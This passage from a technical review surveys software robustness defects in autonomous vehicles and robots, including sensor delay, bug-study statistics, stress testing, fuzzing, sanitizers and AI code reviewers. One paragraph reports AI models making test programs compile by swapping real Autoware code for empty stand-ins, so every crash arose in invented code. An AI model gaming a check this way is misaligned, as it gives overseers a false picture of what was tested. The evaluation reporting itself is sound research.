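| Overall driving score | 34.0 | 32.9 |

Fresher commands kept the car on its route but didn't improve the overall score, which also penalises collisions and traffic offences. The new system hit other vehicles 11.2 times per kilometre, compared with 3.2 for the original LMDrive. The team attributes the extra collisions to traffic that the small network had not learned to handle. The team tested the slower setting only once. A complete step took 58 milliseconds, so the system would miss its 50-millisecond deadline unless the simulator waited.

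A fast controller can also make up for slow perception. *Beyond Planning* (2026) tested a driving network with a delay of 0.1 seconds. When perception ran only five times a second and the car held each command until the next, the driving score collapsed. The score hardly changed when a controller kept correcting steering and speed between perception results. The controller took less than half a millisecond per cycle, while perception took about 16 milliseconds.

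*RAVEL* (2026) uses simulated robots that handle moving objects to separate the effects of old images and infrequent updates, which usually occur together. Old images did more harm in these tasks. Increasing the image's age from two control steps to eight cut the success rate from 46.9% to 31.1%. Keeping the age at two steps but updating the large model's view only every eight steps cut the rate from 46.9% to 38.2%.

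General-purpose AI models are far slower. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four of them driving a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones at walking to jogging pace, with a safety driver ready to brake. The car followed its current command while the model generated the next one, and braked when the command expired.

| Model | Median time before a movement command | Best progress |
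|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.9 s | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4 s | 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.5 s | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.2 s | 45% |

When GPT-6 Astra drove, the car typically moved about 4 metres between the last image and the start of the new command. On its second attempt, the model drove more slowly, requested 33 observations instead of 13, and finished the course. Claude Fable 5.1's best attempt ended at a bend, where the model ordered too gentle a turn 20 seconds after its last image.

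However, eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first turn, where the models misread which side of the cones to drive on, so delay was not the main obstacle. The ranking is also uncertain because each model had only one series of attempts.

### Can training make a detector tolerate delay?

Most of the detectors above were trained only on synchronised data, but developers can also train them on late data. Fan and colleagues at Zoox gave their network the time difference between each lidar or radar point and the image, and added about one example with a simulated delay for every 80 normal ones. With the camera 0.1 seconds late, the F1 score rose from 6.3% to 26.8% for pedestrians and from 36.6% to 52.1% for cars, close to the scores with no delay. Accuracy on synchronised data hardly changed. Raising the share to around one delayed example for every five normal ones made the detector worse on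 both synchronised and late data.

Longer delays are harder to recover from. *AsyncBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called CMT on nuScenes with lidar data arriving half a second late. The scores below combine average precision with errors in position, size and velocity.

| Lidar data and method | All objects | Moving objects |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 72.9 | 47.5 |
| Late, no correction | 43.2 | 26.1 |
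| Late, corrected for the car's own movement | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| Late, detector trained with delays | 67.6 | 41.5 |
| Late, AsyncBEV | 70.0 | 43.4 |

Correcting for the car's own movement realigns parked cars and buildings but hardly helps with moving objects. AsyncBEV adds a network that estimates the velocity of objects in each part of the scene, and multiplies it by the delay to get the distance to shift the lidar information. For a cyclist moving at 5 metres per second and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the shift is 2.5 metres. With no delay the shift is zero, which limits any loss of accuracy on synchronised data.

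Training with delays alone can make a detector less accurate when its sensors are synchronised. It lowered the synchronised score of a second detector, UniBEV, from 66.7 to 60.2. With the lidar half a second late, the retrained UniBEV scored 54.5, while UniBEV with only the correction for the car's own movement scored 58.9. AsyncBEV scored higher on both tests, at 65.7 and 63.3.

The benefit of training with delayed data is less clear for driving models. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, training the small network with summaries of random age reduced the average error in its planned waypoints from 3.7 to 3.1 centimetres. But that comparison used recorded drives and current summaries, so it doesn't show how much the training helps a moving car when the summaries are old.

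Forecasting can extrapolate a cyclist's path from earlier sensor data, but no amount of training lets it locate a child who stepped out from behind a van after the last image.

These methods also need an accurate measure of how late the data are. Wang and colleagues assume that the delay is known, and Zoox's network receives time differences calculated from timestamps. If a clock fault makes half-second-old lidar data look current, AsyncBEV calculates a shift of zero and leaves the cyclist 2.5 metres out of place. If the fault makes current data look half a second old, AsyncBEV moves a correctly placed cyclist 2.5 metres away from its position in the image, because it corrects for movement that hasn't happened.

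## How common is each class of defect?

Memory errors make up 2% to 3% of the bugs that researchers have counted in Apollo and Autoware, and concurrency faults, such as race conditions and deadlocks, make up about 1% or less. The researchers did not count NaN or stale-data defects separately. The figures cover only bugs recorded in the projects' public repositories, so they leave out defects that nobody noticed.

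### What developers have fixed

In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (2020), Garcia, Feng and colleagues searched the titles and tags of accepted code changes for words such as "fix", "bug" and "error". Two researchers then read each change and assigned a cause. The most common causes among the 499 bugs were wrongly implemented algorithms (139) and configuration mistakes (136). More than half of the configuration mistakes caused errors in building or installing the software.

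Chen and colleagues later classified 1,331 bug fixes from the same two projects, including the traffic-light fix described earlier. A different team, also cited as Chen and colleagues, studied 121 bugs in how parts of ROS robots and drones interact. *ROBUST* (Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2024) collects 221 bugs from seven ROS systems and recreates each faulty version so that other researchers can run it.

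*Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) classified 215 bugs in two open-source drone autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) assembled 33 defects in Nav2, navigation software for mobile robots, to test how well AI models repair robot code.

| Study | Sample | Period | Relevant counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware | To July 2019 | Numerical: 29 (5.8%). Memory: 15 (3.0%). Concurrency: 6 (1.2%) |
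| Chen and colleagues, bug fixes | 1,331 fixes in Apollo and Autoware | To November 2023 | Memory: 30 (2.3%). Concurrency: 0.3% of fix patterns |
| Chen and colleagues, interaction bugs | 121 bugs in ten ROS projects | Published 2025 | Concurrency: 16 (13.2%) |
| Timperley and colleagues | 221 bugs in seven ROS systems | 2010–2018 | Bugs that appear at run time: 156 |
| Taylor and colleagues | 215 bugs in PX4 and ArduPilot | 2016–2019 | Mishandled sensor faults: 44 (20%). Memory, concurrency and everything else except logic errors: about 12% |
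| Tuzikov | 33 defects in Nav2 | Code from April 2026 | Input validation: 17 (52%). Memory: 3 (9%) |

The 13.2% for interaction bugs consists of 12 synchronisation faults and 4 cases in which a programmer chose the wrong executor or callback group. It is high partly because the team searched for bugs between components, using keywords that included "callback". The search started from 1,402 bug reports, of which the team confirmed 364 as interaction bugs and analysed a random third of those. If that third is typical, about 48 of the 1,402 reports (3.4%) concern concurrency. The true share could be higher, because the keyword search may have missed some concurrency bugs.

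Other studies sort bugs in ways that don't match the four families. *UAV bugs dataset and taxonomy* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists 569 bugs in PX4 and ArduPilot, of which 168 are specific to drones. Its eight drone-specific types include wrong limits on a setting, misused formulas and faulty initialisation. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) summarises a study of 235 bugs in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. That study groups bugs by component. The largest share, 31%, is in the code that connects openpilot to particular car models.

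### Where NaN and stale data disappear

Garcia and colleagues define a numerical bug as any incorrect calculation, value or use of a number. The 29 numerical bugs can therefore include errors that don't involve NaN, such as a wrong formula for braking distance. A missing NaN check might instead count as a missing condition, a separate category with 20 bugs.

The classification of the 1,331 bug fixes has no category for NaN or stale data either. Fixes for some of these defects may be among the 147 that added a condition to handle a special case. Others may be in unexpected categories, as the traffic-light fix is.

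Race conditions can also fall into more than one category. In the Nav2 race described earlier, one callback released a map while another was trying to read it. The interaction study counts this as a synchronisation fault, but someone who saw only the crash could reasonably call it a memory error.

The percentages also depend on what else is in the sample. Garcia and colleagues include 136 configuration mistakes and 49 documentation errors. Without those, the combined share of memory and concurrency bugs rises from 4.2% to 6.7%.

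### What each sample leaves out

The study of 1,331 fixes includes only fixes that changed a single file. Chen and colleagues chose this rule because a larger change may fix several bugs at once, which makes each one harder to classify. But the rule probably removed many concurrency fixes. C++ programmers usually declare a class's lock in a header file and use it in a separate source file, so adding a lock changes two files, while adding a missing bounds check often takes one new line. The rule may explain part of the gap between the two concurrency shares, 1.2% and 0.3%, although the studies also count differently.

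The rule still allows some bugs that involve several modules. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites ROBUST's finding that robot failures often span several communicating components even when the fix is in one file.

Searching titles for words such as "fix" misses defects that reviewers catch before new code enters the project. For example, a reviewer checking a new feature found that Autoware's TransFusion detector could output 200 NaN objects. The title of that change contained none of the words that Garcia and colleagues searched for.

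Researchers also discard reports they can't understand. Taylor and colleagues started with 394 resolved reports and removed 150 that were duplicate, false, unrelated to the autopilot or too vague to reproduce. Race conditions are hard to reproduce, so they may be overrepresented among the vague reports.

Tuzikov's sample favours defects that appear reliably. It includes a defect only if the faulty and repaired versions behaved differently in repeated simulations, so it would probably exclude a race condition that occurs once in a thousand runs. More than half of the sample concerns settings that someone can change while the robot is running, where missing input checks are a likely fault. The 52% figure for input validation therefore describes this sample, not Nav2 as a whole.

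Stress tests don't show how common each class of defect is either. The ASTAA project's tests often left timestamps unchanged, so they had little chance of finding time-related faults, and the team's paper doesn't give a count for each class.

### Public vulnerability records

A vulnerability record describes a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Haque and colleagues searched the US National Vulnerability Database and kept 372 records, not all about vehicles. The table shows how many of these records support each of the weakness classes most relevant here. A record can support several classes, so adding the counts could include the same record more than once.

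| Family | Weakness class | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point handling | Missing check for NaN or infinity | 18 |
| Floating-point handling | Division by zero that outside data can cause | 15 |
| Arrays and memory | Copy into a fixed buffer without a limit | 71 |
| Arrays and memory | Message field used as an index without a check | 48 |
| Arrays and memory | Integer overflow in a size or index | 15 |
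| Time | Missing check for stale data | 9 |
| Dynamic state | Race on shared safety-critical data | 11 |
| Dynamic state | Check out of date by the time the program relies on it | 3 |

Unlimited copies have almost eight times as many records as missing staleness checks, but this doesn't mean they are eight times as common. A record exists only if someone finds a flaw, recognises it as a security problem and reports it. Security researchers have a strong reason to look for buffer overflows and report them, because an overflow may let an attacker take control of a computer. A developer whose robot acts on an old position is more likely to file an ordinary bug report or restart the robot.

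The counts also depend on how Haque and colleagues matched their classes to codes from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. Each record has one or more of these codes. The main code for missing staleness checks is "operation on a resource after expiration or release". That description also fits a program that uses memory it has already released, so some of the nine records may not involve old sensor data. Likewise, the 18 records for missing NaN checks have not all been confirmed as NaN bugs in vehicles.

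Even accurate labels wouldn't give a defect rate. One record may describe a flaw in a library that thousands of products use, and another a flaw in a single robot. The database also doesn't record how much code people examined to find these flaws. Haque and colleagues attribute the low counts for driving-specific classes to the limits of public records.

### Rare, or rarely noticed?

Because developers rarely report memory and concurrency errors, Garcia and colleagues infer that these errors are probably rare.

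Memory errors may be less frequent because they often crash the program, which gives developers a reason to investigate, and because tools can find many of them before release. Taylor and colleagues believe that memory bugs are less frequent in PX4 and ArduPilot because both projects test their code with Valgrind, a program that detects memory errors as the software runs.

The inference is much weaker for defects that leave no obvious trace. If a car brakes late because its planner used an old position, the developer may blame the planner's algorithm, adjust a setting and record the problem as an algorithm bug. Someone has to check the timestamps to find the real cause.

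Several studies suggest that repositories undercount such defects. *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* compared reported bugs in PX4 and ArduPilot with simulations, and found that the repositories under-reported the frequency and impact of mishandled sensor readings. Tuzikov's search included reading the code. The fixes for 14 of the 33 Nav2 defects appear in no public record, so a study that counts published fixes would miss them.

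Automatic scans of ArduPilot's code also show that a project can contain many flaws that no user has reported. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) reports that monthly scans with the commercial tool Coverity identified 889 defects over four years. Taylor and colleagues reviewed 206 resolved bug reports from the same project for 2016 to 2019. The two numbers don't measure the same thing, because many of the 889 defects may never have affected a flight.

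Developers often have no test that would reveal a fault. Tuzikov notes that only 15 of the 156 run-time bugs in the ROBUST collection came with a test that exercises them. Some teams don't test for robustness. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2019 survey that asked people what they checked. Of the 36 who answered that question, 83% checked performance and 61% checked robustness. The survey is small, and only 9% of all its respondents worked in the car industry.

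Differences in detection rates could reverse the ranking. If developers noticed 60% of memory bugs but only 10% of concurrency bugs, the 15 memory bugs and 6 concurrency bugs that Garcia and colleagues counted would imply 25 actual memory bugs and 60 actual concurrency bugs. These detection rates are invented, but nothing in the repositories rules them out.

Under-detection is therefore the better explanation for the low counts of races, NaN and stale data, though the evidence doesn't show how many of these defects go undetected. The lack of a category for NaN or stale data doesn't show that they are rare. Hardly any of the Autoware validation checks counted earlier test whether a number is valid, which is another reason to doubt that NaN defects are rare there.

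### Rare defects with serious effects

A less common type of bug can still cause a large share of accidents. Logic errors made up 68% of the drone bugs that Taylor and colleagues classified, but about 90% of them had no noticeable symptoms. Mishandled sensor faults made up 20% of all bugs but 40% of those that made a drone crash, so they were more than two and a half times as likely as other bugs to cause a crash.

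Garcia and colleagues recorded symptoms for each cause, which allows a similar comparison for cars. The last column combines the symptoms that directly affect driving, such as a wrong speed, lane position or trajectory.

| Cause | Bugs | Program crashed | Program hung | Affected driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 29 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Missing condition check | 20 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Memory | 15 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
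| Concurrency | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| All 499 bugs | 499 | 53 | 3 | 140 |

Memory errors account for 3% of the bugs but 19% of the program crashes, and concurrency faults caused all three hangs. Numerical bugs almost never crashed the program, but nearly half of them affected how the car drove, compared with 28% of all bugs. Of these groups, numerical bugs are the most likely to cause silent failures, although they include wrong formulas as well as invalid numbers.

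The table probably understates how much memory and concurrency faults affect driving. Bug reports that mention a software crash rarely explain what the vehicle would do next, such as stop or keep accelerating. Garcia and colleagues therefore labelled a bug as a safety or security problem only if the report clearly described it as one, which left just five bugs.

Chen and colleagues suggest judging severity by symptoms, and consider a crash clearly worse than a display error. This is a reasonable starting point, but the same crash that only requires a restart in a parked car can be dangerous at motorway speed.

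## Which tests and tools find these defects?

A test finds a robustness defect only if its input triggers the defect and the tester notices the failure. Ordinary test drives often meet neither condition, so testers deliberately feed the software bad data and add checks for failures a person would miss.

### From operating systems to robots

The method began with ordinary software. Ballista, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University, called an operating system's functions with values from a dictionary of inputs likely to cause failures, such as the largest possible integer and NaN. The dictionary also held harmless values, such as small positive integers, as Hutchison and colleagues explain. For example, if a function takes a file and a length and rejects bad files at once, a test needs a good file to reach the code that handles a length of −1.

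Ballista's developers tested 30 systems, including Windows 95 through XP, and most had a failure rate above 10%. They also found 57 functions that could crash the whole operating system when called once with invalid arguments.

Testing with a dictionary of special values finds some defects much faster than testing with random data. Filling a 64-bit floating-point number with random bits produces NaN about once in 2,048 tries, but infinity only about once in 9 billion billion.

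ASTAA, the stress-testing project that supplied the examples for the four families, adapted the method to robots. Calling one function with a bad value reveals little about a robot, because much of its code runs only after a start-up sequence or in a certain mode. A controller also needs sensor readings that respond to its own commands, which invented messages can't provide. ASTAA therefore runs the whole robot, real or simulated, and changes chosen fields in live messages between modules, leaving all other data unchanged.

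Every test case has the same form. This one would suit the Autoware car as it approaches the cyclist:

```
for all messages of type Odometry on the channel "own motion"
between 12.0 s and 12.5 s,
set the field "forward speed" to NaN
```

ASTAA picks the times at random and takes the value from the dictionary. If the car's motion messages arrive 50 times a second, this test corrupts 25 of them. During the test, monitors check safety invariants, such as "the absolute speed is at most the limit". The messages after 12.5 seconds also matter, because if the software's speed estimate is still NaN at 13 seconds, a filter has stored the bad value.

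A person must first describe the robot's messages, start-up sequence and safety rules. Intercepting messages also requires rerouting them through the test program, which can be difficult. For modules without a feedback loop, such as some planners, testers can instead edit a recorded log and replay it. More than half of the bugs found with ASTAA came from tests of separate subsystems.

### Reducing a failure to its cause

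A failed run may involve thousands of messages. ASTAA records all of them, because timing varies between runs and the same test case may not fail twice. If the system can replay the log, a technique called *delta debugging* removes parts of it and keeps any shorter version that still causes the failure. If one message out of 4,096 causes the failure, halving the log 12 times isolates it.

A second algorithm then varies the fields of the remaining messages to find which ones matter to the failure. Some of those fields have ordinary values. For example, a bad speed might cause a failure only when another field puts the vehicle in reverse, and a developer needs to know both conditions.

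### Why testers left timestamps alone

When ASTAA's testers changed a timestamp or a sequence number, the receiver usually rejected the message or stopped at a simple check. These early failures hid more serious faults deeper in the software, so the testers often left such fields unchanged.

Leaving timestamps unchanged was sensible for finding most kinds of bug, but it left stale data largely untested. Changing them at random wouldn't have helped much, because the dangerous messages usually have plausible timestamps but arrive late or stop arriving. A tester can reproduce these faults by delaying messages for two seconds or stopping the sender, then check that the car slows down.

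### What ASTAA found

Over five years, the team tested 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms, and vehicles for land, sea and air. Its analysis covers more than 150 bugs from only 11 projects because some owners would not let the team publish results even in aggregate.

| What triggered the bug | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| One bad value in one field | 42% |
| Bad values in several fields of one message | 22% |
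| Bad values in more than one message | 8% |
| No bad value, usually a configuration error | About 5% |

The bug reports lacked the detail to classify the rest. A single bad message during normal operation could trigger most of the bugs, but often only in the right circumstances. Some bugs appeared only when 10 to 14 fields met certain conditions, which a test that generated whole messages at random would almost never produce.

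Of the 133 bugs that the team could classify by their dependence on surrounding messages, 74 appeared only in combination with other messages. Of these, 36 needed messages beforehand, to start the robot or put it in a certain mode, 14 needed them afterwards, to make the damage visible, and 24 needed both. Ballista-style tests of single function calls would probably have missed these 74 bugs.

Most of the systems were prototypes, so production software may have fewer such bugs, although the team also found them in mature libraries. The team did not try other methods on the same robots, so the results don't show whether ASTAA finds more than code review or fuzzing would.

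### How much do crash checks miss?

Checks for crashes and hangs caught about 69% of ASTAA's findings overall but missed 64% on one system with written safety requirements. In *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness*, Katz, Hutchison and colleagues measured the same gap on two simulated robots by corrupting recorded messages and checking each run against hand-written safety rules. Among the runs that broke a rule, a check for crashes caught 44% on a research robot and 6% on the Fetch, a commercial warehouse robot.

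Writing good rules is laborious, and the published example for the Fetch has a common flaw. It reports a violation if a joint's absolute velocity is above 0.1, so it doesn't catch a NaN velocity. The team lists NaN among the typical values for such tests, so unless another rule covers NaN, this monitor would miss a failure that the test might cause.

The team also tested a method that doesn't use rules. It records how the program normally runs, such as how many instructions it executes and how often it writes to memory, and flags unusual runs. The best version caught every violation on the research robot with no false alarms. On the Fetch, it caught half the violations, and a quarter of its alarms were false. The method can't detect a wrong speed that passes through the same code as a correct one, so it can supplement safety rules but not replace them.

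### Do control loops absorb a single bad value?

One bad value may do no harm, because driving software recalculates its commands many times a second. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) provides strong evidence for this. *Fault injection* means deliberately corrupting part of a running system to observe the effect. The researchers tested Apollo and NVIDIA's DriveAV this way in simulated traffic. In 5,000 random experiments over several weeks, no car came within 1 metre of an obstacle ahead or left its lane.

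In 2,400 runs, the researchers flipped bits in the graphics processor's calculations. This silently changed a steering, throttle or brake command in 1.9% of the runs, and the car recovered every time. The software crashed or hung in another 7.35%, and the researchers expected backup systems to handle those failures.

To find the worst possible moments for a fault to occur, the team then trained a statistical model to predict how each fault would affect the car's *safety margin*, the free distance ahead minus the distance the car needs to stop. For Apollo, the model selected 561 single faults in less than four hours. When the team simulated them, 460 caused a hazard, nearly always an accident involving a pedestrian.

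In one example, a car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second when another vehicle cuts in and reduces the safety margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car can no longer stop in time. Random testing missed the 460 hazards because they came from only 68 of 7,200 moments, but a fleet that drives every day will encounter many such moments.

The objection is weaker still for NaN, because the team corrupted module outputs only with finite values, such as the maximum throttle or twice the measured speed. A NaN would never leave the simple filter described earlier, whereas a finite error fades. With a weight of 0.2, a distance reading that is 10 metres too long shifts the estimate by 2 metres. Each good reading then removes a fifth of the remaining error, leaving about 0.2 metres after ten.

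Software defects also tend to repeat, unlike a flipped bit, which is usually a single event. In one run, the team held the throttle at its maximum for 30 consecutive frames, and the car had too little time to stop. A planner that keeps reading the same old message would cause a similar lasting error.

### Can an outside input reach the flaw?

Testing one module alone is fast, but the developer may reply that no real input could ever produce the bad value. Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, in *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, describe a method called RIOT that works backwards from the module to the robot's external inputs:

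1. Feed exceptional values to the module until it fails.
2. Shorten the log and derive a general rule for the inputs that cause the failure.
3. Vary the robot's external inputs and observe which of them affect the fields in the rule.
4. Search for external values that satisfy the rule.

The team demonstrated RIOT on the Husky, a wheeled robot. A test crashed the robot's navigation module, and delta debugging reduced a few thousand messages to a single map update. The module crashed when the product of two fields, x and y, was negative or very large. The robot's velocity and destination affected these fields. The search then found that destinations in a strip along the lower part of the map crashed the module.

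These destinations are ordinary map positions, so a dictionary of exceptional values would not contain them. The team estimates that fuzzing would need about 60,000 tests for a 90% chance of hitting the strip, which implies a chance of roughly 1 in 26,000 per test.

According to a footnote, the standard Husky software ignores these map updates, and the team changed the code to use them. Without that change, no external input could trigger the crash, so the developer's objection would have been correct for the original robot, at least until someone else made the same change. RIOT can show that a flaw is reachable, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is unreachable.

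### Fuzzing

Fuzzing runs a program with huge numbers of random or mutated inputs. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026) says testers don't need a description of correct behaviour, because they look for crashes, timeouts and errors that sanitizers report.

Many fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches. Suppose a lidar decoder processes a block only if it starts with a particular two-byte marker. A random block has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing this check. When a block passes, the fuzzer keeps it because it reached new code, then mutates the bytes after the marker, so it doesn't have to find the marker again.

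Decoders suit fuzzing because they take raw bytes. In the Velodyne driver that used the raw direction as a table position, 45% of possible 16-bit values lay outside the table, so a fuzzer would have tried one of them almost immediately. Planners are harder to fuzz because they need a map, a route and a consistent series of messages before most of their code runs.

Some fuzzers are designed for robots. ROZZ and RoboFuzz vary the timing of messages as well as their content. RVFuzzer changes a vehicle's control settings and uses unstable movement to guide its search for settings that the software should have rejected.

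Other tools vary the driving conditions but keep the messages valid. *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) presents DriveFuzz, which varies the weather, the road's grip and the movements of other road users in a simulator. It checks for collisions and traffic violations, and favours scenarios in which the car drives badly. DriveFuzz found 30 new bugs in Autoware and a simpler driving program. The team attributed 22 to faulty logic, 6 to missing features and 2 to wrong settings, and none to invalid numbers, memory errors or races. The team may have missed some causes, but one would expect this result when every simulated sensor sends well-formed data on time.

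It can also be unclear what counts as a failure when a test changes sensor data. In *FuzzSense*, Roberts, Teply and colleagues (2025) added lidar points in front of a simulated Autoware car, which then braked or stopped. They treat this as a vulnerability, but braking for a solid-looking cluster of points is usually right, so the test reveals more about false sensor data than about a missing check.

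### Sanitizers

A short lidar packet made the Velodyne driver read neighbouring memory, but the driver didn't crash. A fuzzer that detected only crashes could have sent thousands of such packets without finding the defect. Sanitizers expose errors like this by adding checks to the compiled program.

The *address sanitizer* surrounds each block of reserved memory with a forbidden zone and checks every memory access. If a program reserves memory for 100 distances, numbered from 0, and then writes to index 100, just past the end, the sanitizer stops the program and reports the line of code. It can miss an access that jumps over the forbidden zone into another valid block. It also normally misses an overrun from one field into the next inside the same object, such as a write past the distances that could overwrite a speed limit stored directly after them.

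The *undefined-behaviour sanitizer* reports operations whose result C++ leaves undefined. With the right options, it reports the conversion of a NaN to an integer, which can turn an invalid lidar coordinate into a bad array position. But C++ allows a NaN to be compared with a limit, so the sanitizer doesn't report a NaN that passes through a steering limiter. By default, it also doesn't report unsigned integers that wrap around, as in Nav2's check of a map's width and height, because C++ defines that result.

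The *thread sanitizer* records which threads access each piece of memory and how they coordinate. It can report a data race even if the timing was harmless in that run. But the test must run the two conflicting callbacks on different threads, so a test that starts the module with a single-threaded executor will miss the race. The sanitizer also can't detect events that happen in the wrong order without a data race, such as "stop" running before "engage".

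All these checks slow a program down, the thread sanitizer often by a factor of 5 to 15. A controller that must send a command every 0.03 seconds may miss its deadlines, which changes the timing under test. Testers can reduce this problem by replaying recorded data at a lower speed. Compilers can't combine the address and thread sanitizers in one build, so testers need separate runs.

### Static analysis

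A *static analyser* examines source code without running it, so it can check branches that no test has reached. For example, it might follow a message field through the program and warn if the code uses the field's value as an array index without first checking its range.

Haque and colleagues judged that 12 of their 18 weakness classes can be written as rules of this kind, including missing NaN checks, unchecked indexes and races on shared data. Rules for robots take extra work because a standard analyser doesn't account for ROS 2 running callbacks on several threads or treat message fields as outside input. The researchers had to describe how ROS 2 passes messages to callbacks before their rules for tracking message data in the analyser CodeQL returned any results.

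Missing age checks are one of the six classes that the researchers consider impossible to express directly. The defect is missing code, and nothing in the syntax shows where that code should be. A rule could flag every callback without an age check, but Autoware has more than 1,200 callbacks that receive messages, and many don't need one, such as those that only record data.

The table shows which methods can detect each family of defects, based on how the methods work. "Yes" means that the method can detect the defects if the test runs the faulty code.

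| Method | Invalid numbers | Memory errors | Stale data | Race conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional values in live messages | Yes, with safety invariants | If the program crashes or breaks an invariant | Rarely, if timestamps stay unchanged | By luck |
| Delayed, repeated or missing messages | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, with safety invariants | Sometimes |
| Address sanitizer | No | Most | No | Only if they cause a memory error |
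| Undefined-behaviour sanitizer | Some conversions and divisions | Some | No | No |
| Thread sanitizer | No | A few | No | Data races only |
| Static analysis | With special rules | Many | Hardly any | Some missing locks |
| Simulated traffic with valid data | By luck | By luck | By luck | By luck |

Tests and tools cover memory errors best and stale data worst. A developer who runs only the standard tools will rarely get a report of stale data, which is consistent with the suspicion that repositories undercount it.

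### Language models as code reviewers

A language model can analyze what code is for as well as how it is written, so it may flag a steering function that has no check for old data. Haque and colleagues tested this on 161 functions from an older version of Autoware. They used later fixes to identify 46 weak places in that version, and counted a model's report as correct if it fell within 10 lines of one.

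| Reviewer | Known weak places found |
|---|---|
| Codestral 22B, with descriptions of the 18 classes | 35 of 46 (76%) |
| Codestral 22B, without them | 32 of 46 (70%) |
| gpt-oss 20B, with descriptions of the 18 classes | 20 of 46 (43%) |
| gpt-oss 20B, without them | 10 of 46 (22%) |
| The analyser cppcheck | 1 of 46 (2%) |
| CodeQL, Semgrep and the Clang Static Analyzer | 0 |

A reviewer that flags enough lines will hit some weak places by accident. To measure this effect, the researchers moved each model's reports to random lines within the functions it had flagged. Codestral's best result fell from 76% to an average of 38%, so about half of its original score reflects skill at locating the fault.

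The static analysers had a harder task than it appears from the table. Only 77 of the 2,300 alerts they raised across the code were in the 161 functions. Before the study began, developers may also have fixed the defects that such tools detect, leaving mainly those the tools miss. The comparison shows that language models add something to static analysis, but not that static analysis is useless.

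False alarms are the larger uncertainty. In its best run, Codestral reported 351 possible defects, about 51 of them near a known weak place. The other 300 may be false alarms or previously unknown defects. At the same rate, it would produce about 2,400 reports for someone to check across Autoware's 1,106 safety-critical functions.

### Why none of the findings was confirmed

To separate real defects from mistakes, the researchers had the models write a small test program for each of 187 findings. A finding would count as confirmed if a sanitizer reported an error near the right place while a fuzzer ran the program. No findings were confirmed, because 173 programs didn't compile, 13 ran for 15 minutes without an error, and one compiled too late to run. Most failures came from unknown data types or wrong function calls, because the models lacked information about ROS 2's messages and how to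 start a module.

A companion study by Haque and colleagues used AI models to generate 2,960 test programs for 740 places in Autoware. When a program didn't compile, the model received the error message and tried again. It often got the program to compile by replacing the real Autoware code with an empty stand-in. Only 652 programs reached the fuzzer, and all 37 crashes occurred in code that the models had made up.

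The test programs used the address and undefined-behaviour sanitizers, which don't report a NaN steering command, an old position or most races. Many genuine findings would have stayed unconfirmed even if every test program had compiled and worked perfectly. Confirming them requires safety invariants and a running system, and the researchers recommend sending fuzzed messages to live ROS 2 modules.

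### What stronger models can do

Both studies used small models that run on a single graphics card, so their results are weak evidence about the best current models. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on security flaws in real software of all kinds. By October 2025, AI agents had found, validated and patched such flaws without human help. Within months, open-weight models matched them in finding and validating flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, almost always without human intervention.

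Results also depend on how people use the models. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that the finalists in a 2025 US government contest found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, and that agents work best in a structured process with several steps. An agent that can explore the build system and run its own tests should have much less trouble compiling a program for Autoware than a model given only one function and a compiler error.

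These successes don't carry over equally to all four types of defect. A security researcher can prove a buffer overflow with an input that crashes the program. It is harder to prove that a missing check for old data is dangerous, because an agent needs a simulator and a definition of safe driving.

*RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) tested whether AI models could repair faults inserted into the navigation software of a simulated robot, including wrong timestamps, coordinates and settings. A repair passed if the robot drove correctly in 21 hidden missions and met some further checks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed on 98 of 100 tasks, but many of its repairs were incomplete when the software had two faults.

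| Model | Passed, out of 50 tasks with two faults | Passed and removed both faults |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49 | 17 |
| GPT 6.1 | 49 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 48 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27 | 9 |

The test's design accounts for part of the shortfall. The instructions asked for minimal repairs, and many of the remaining faults were wrong settings whose correct values weren't in the documentation. When the documentation described the correct code, Opus removed both faults in 14 of 19 successful repairs.

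One example shows why the missions didn't reveal the remaining faults. One fault made the robot steer too weakly, and another removed a rule that slows it down in turns. The weak steering alone made the robot fail 6 of the 21 missions, and both faults together made it fail 16. The missing rule alone caused no failures, because a robot that steers well completes the missions without it. Opus corrected the steering and passed every check without restoring the rule.

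Speed caps, timeouts and age checks have no visible effect until something else fails, so a tester has to cause that failure to find out whether they work.

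## How are these defects prevented or contained?

Simple checks on incoming data could have prevented most of the bugs that the ASTAA stress tests found. Hutchison and colleagues judged that checking single values could have prevented 58 bugs, for example by catching NaN, a negative size or a speed outside its range. Checking that values agree with each other, such as an index with the length of its array, could have prevented another 40. Neither kind of check would have prevented another 14.

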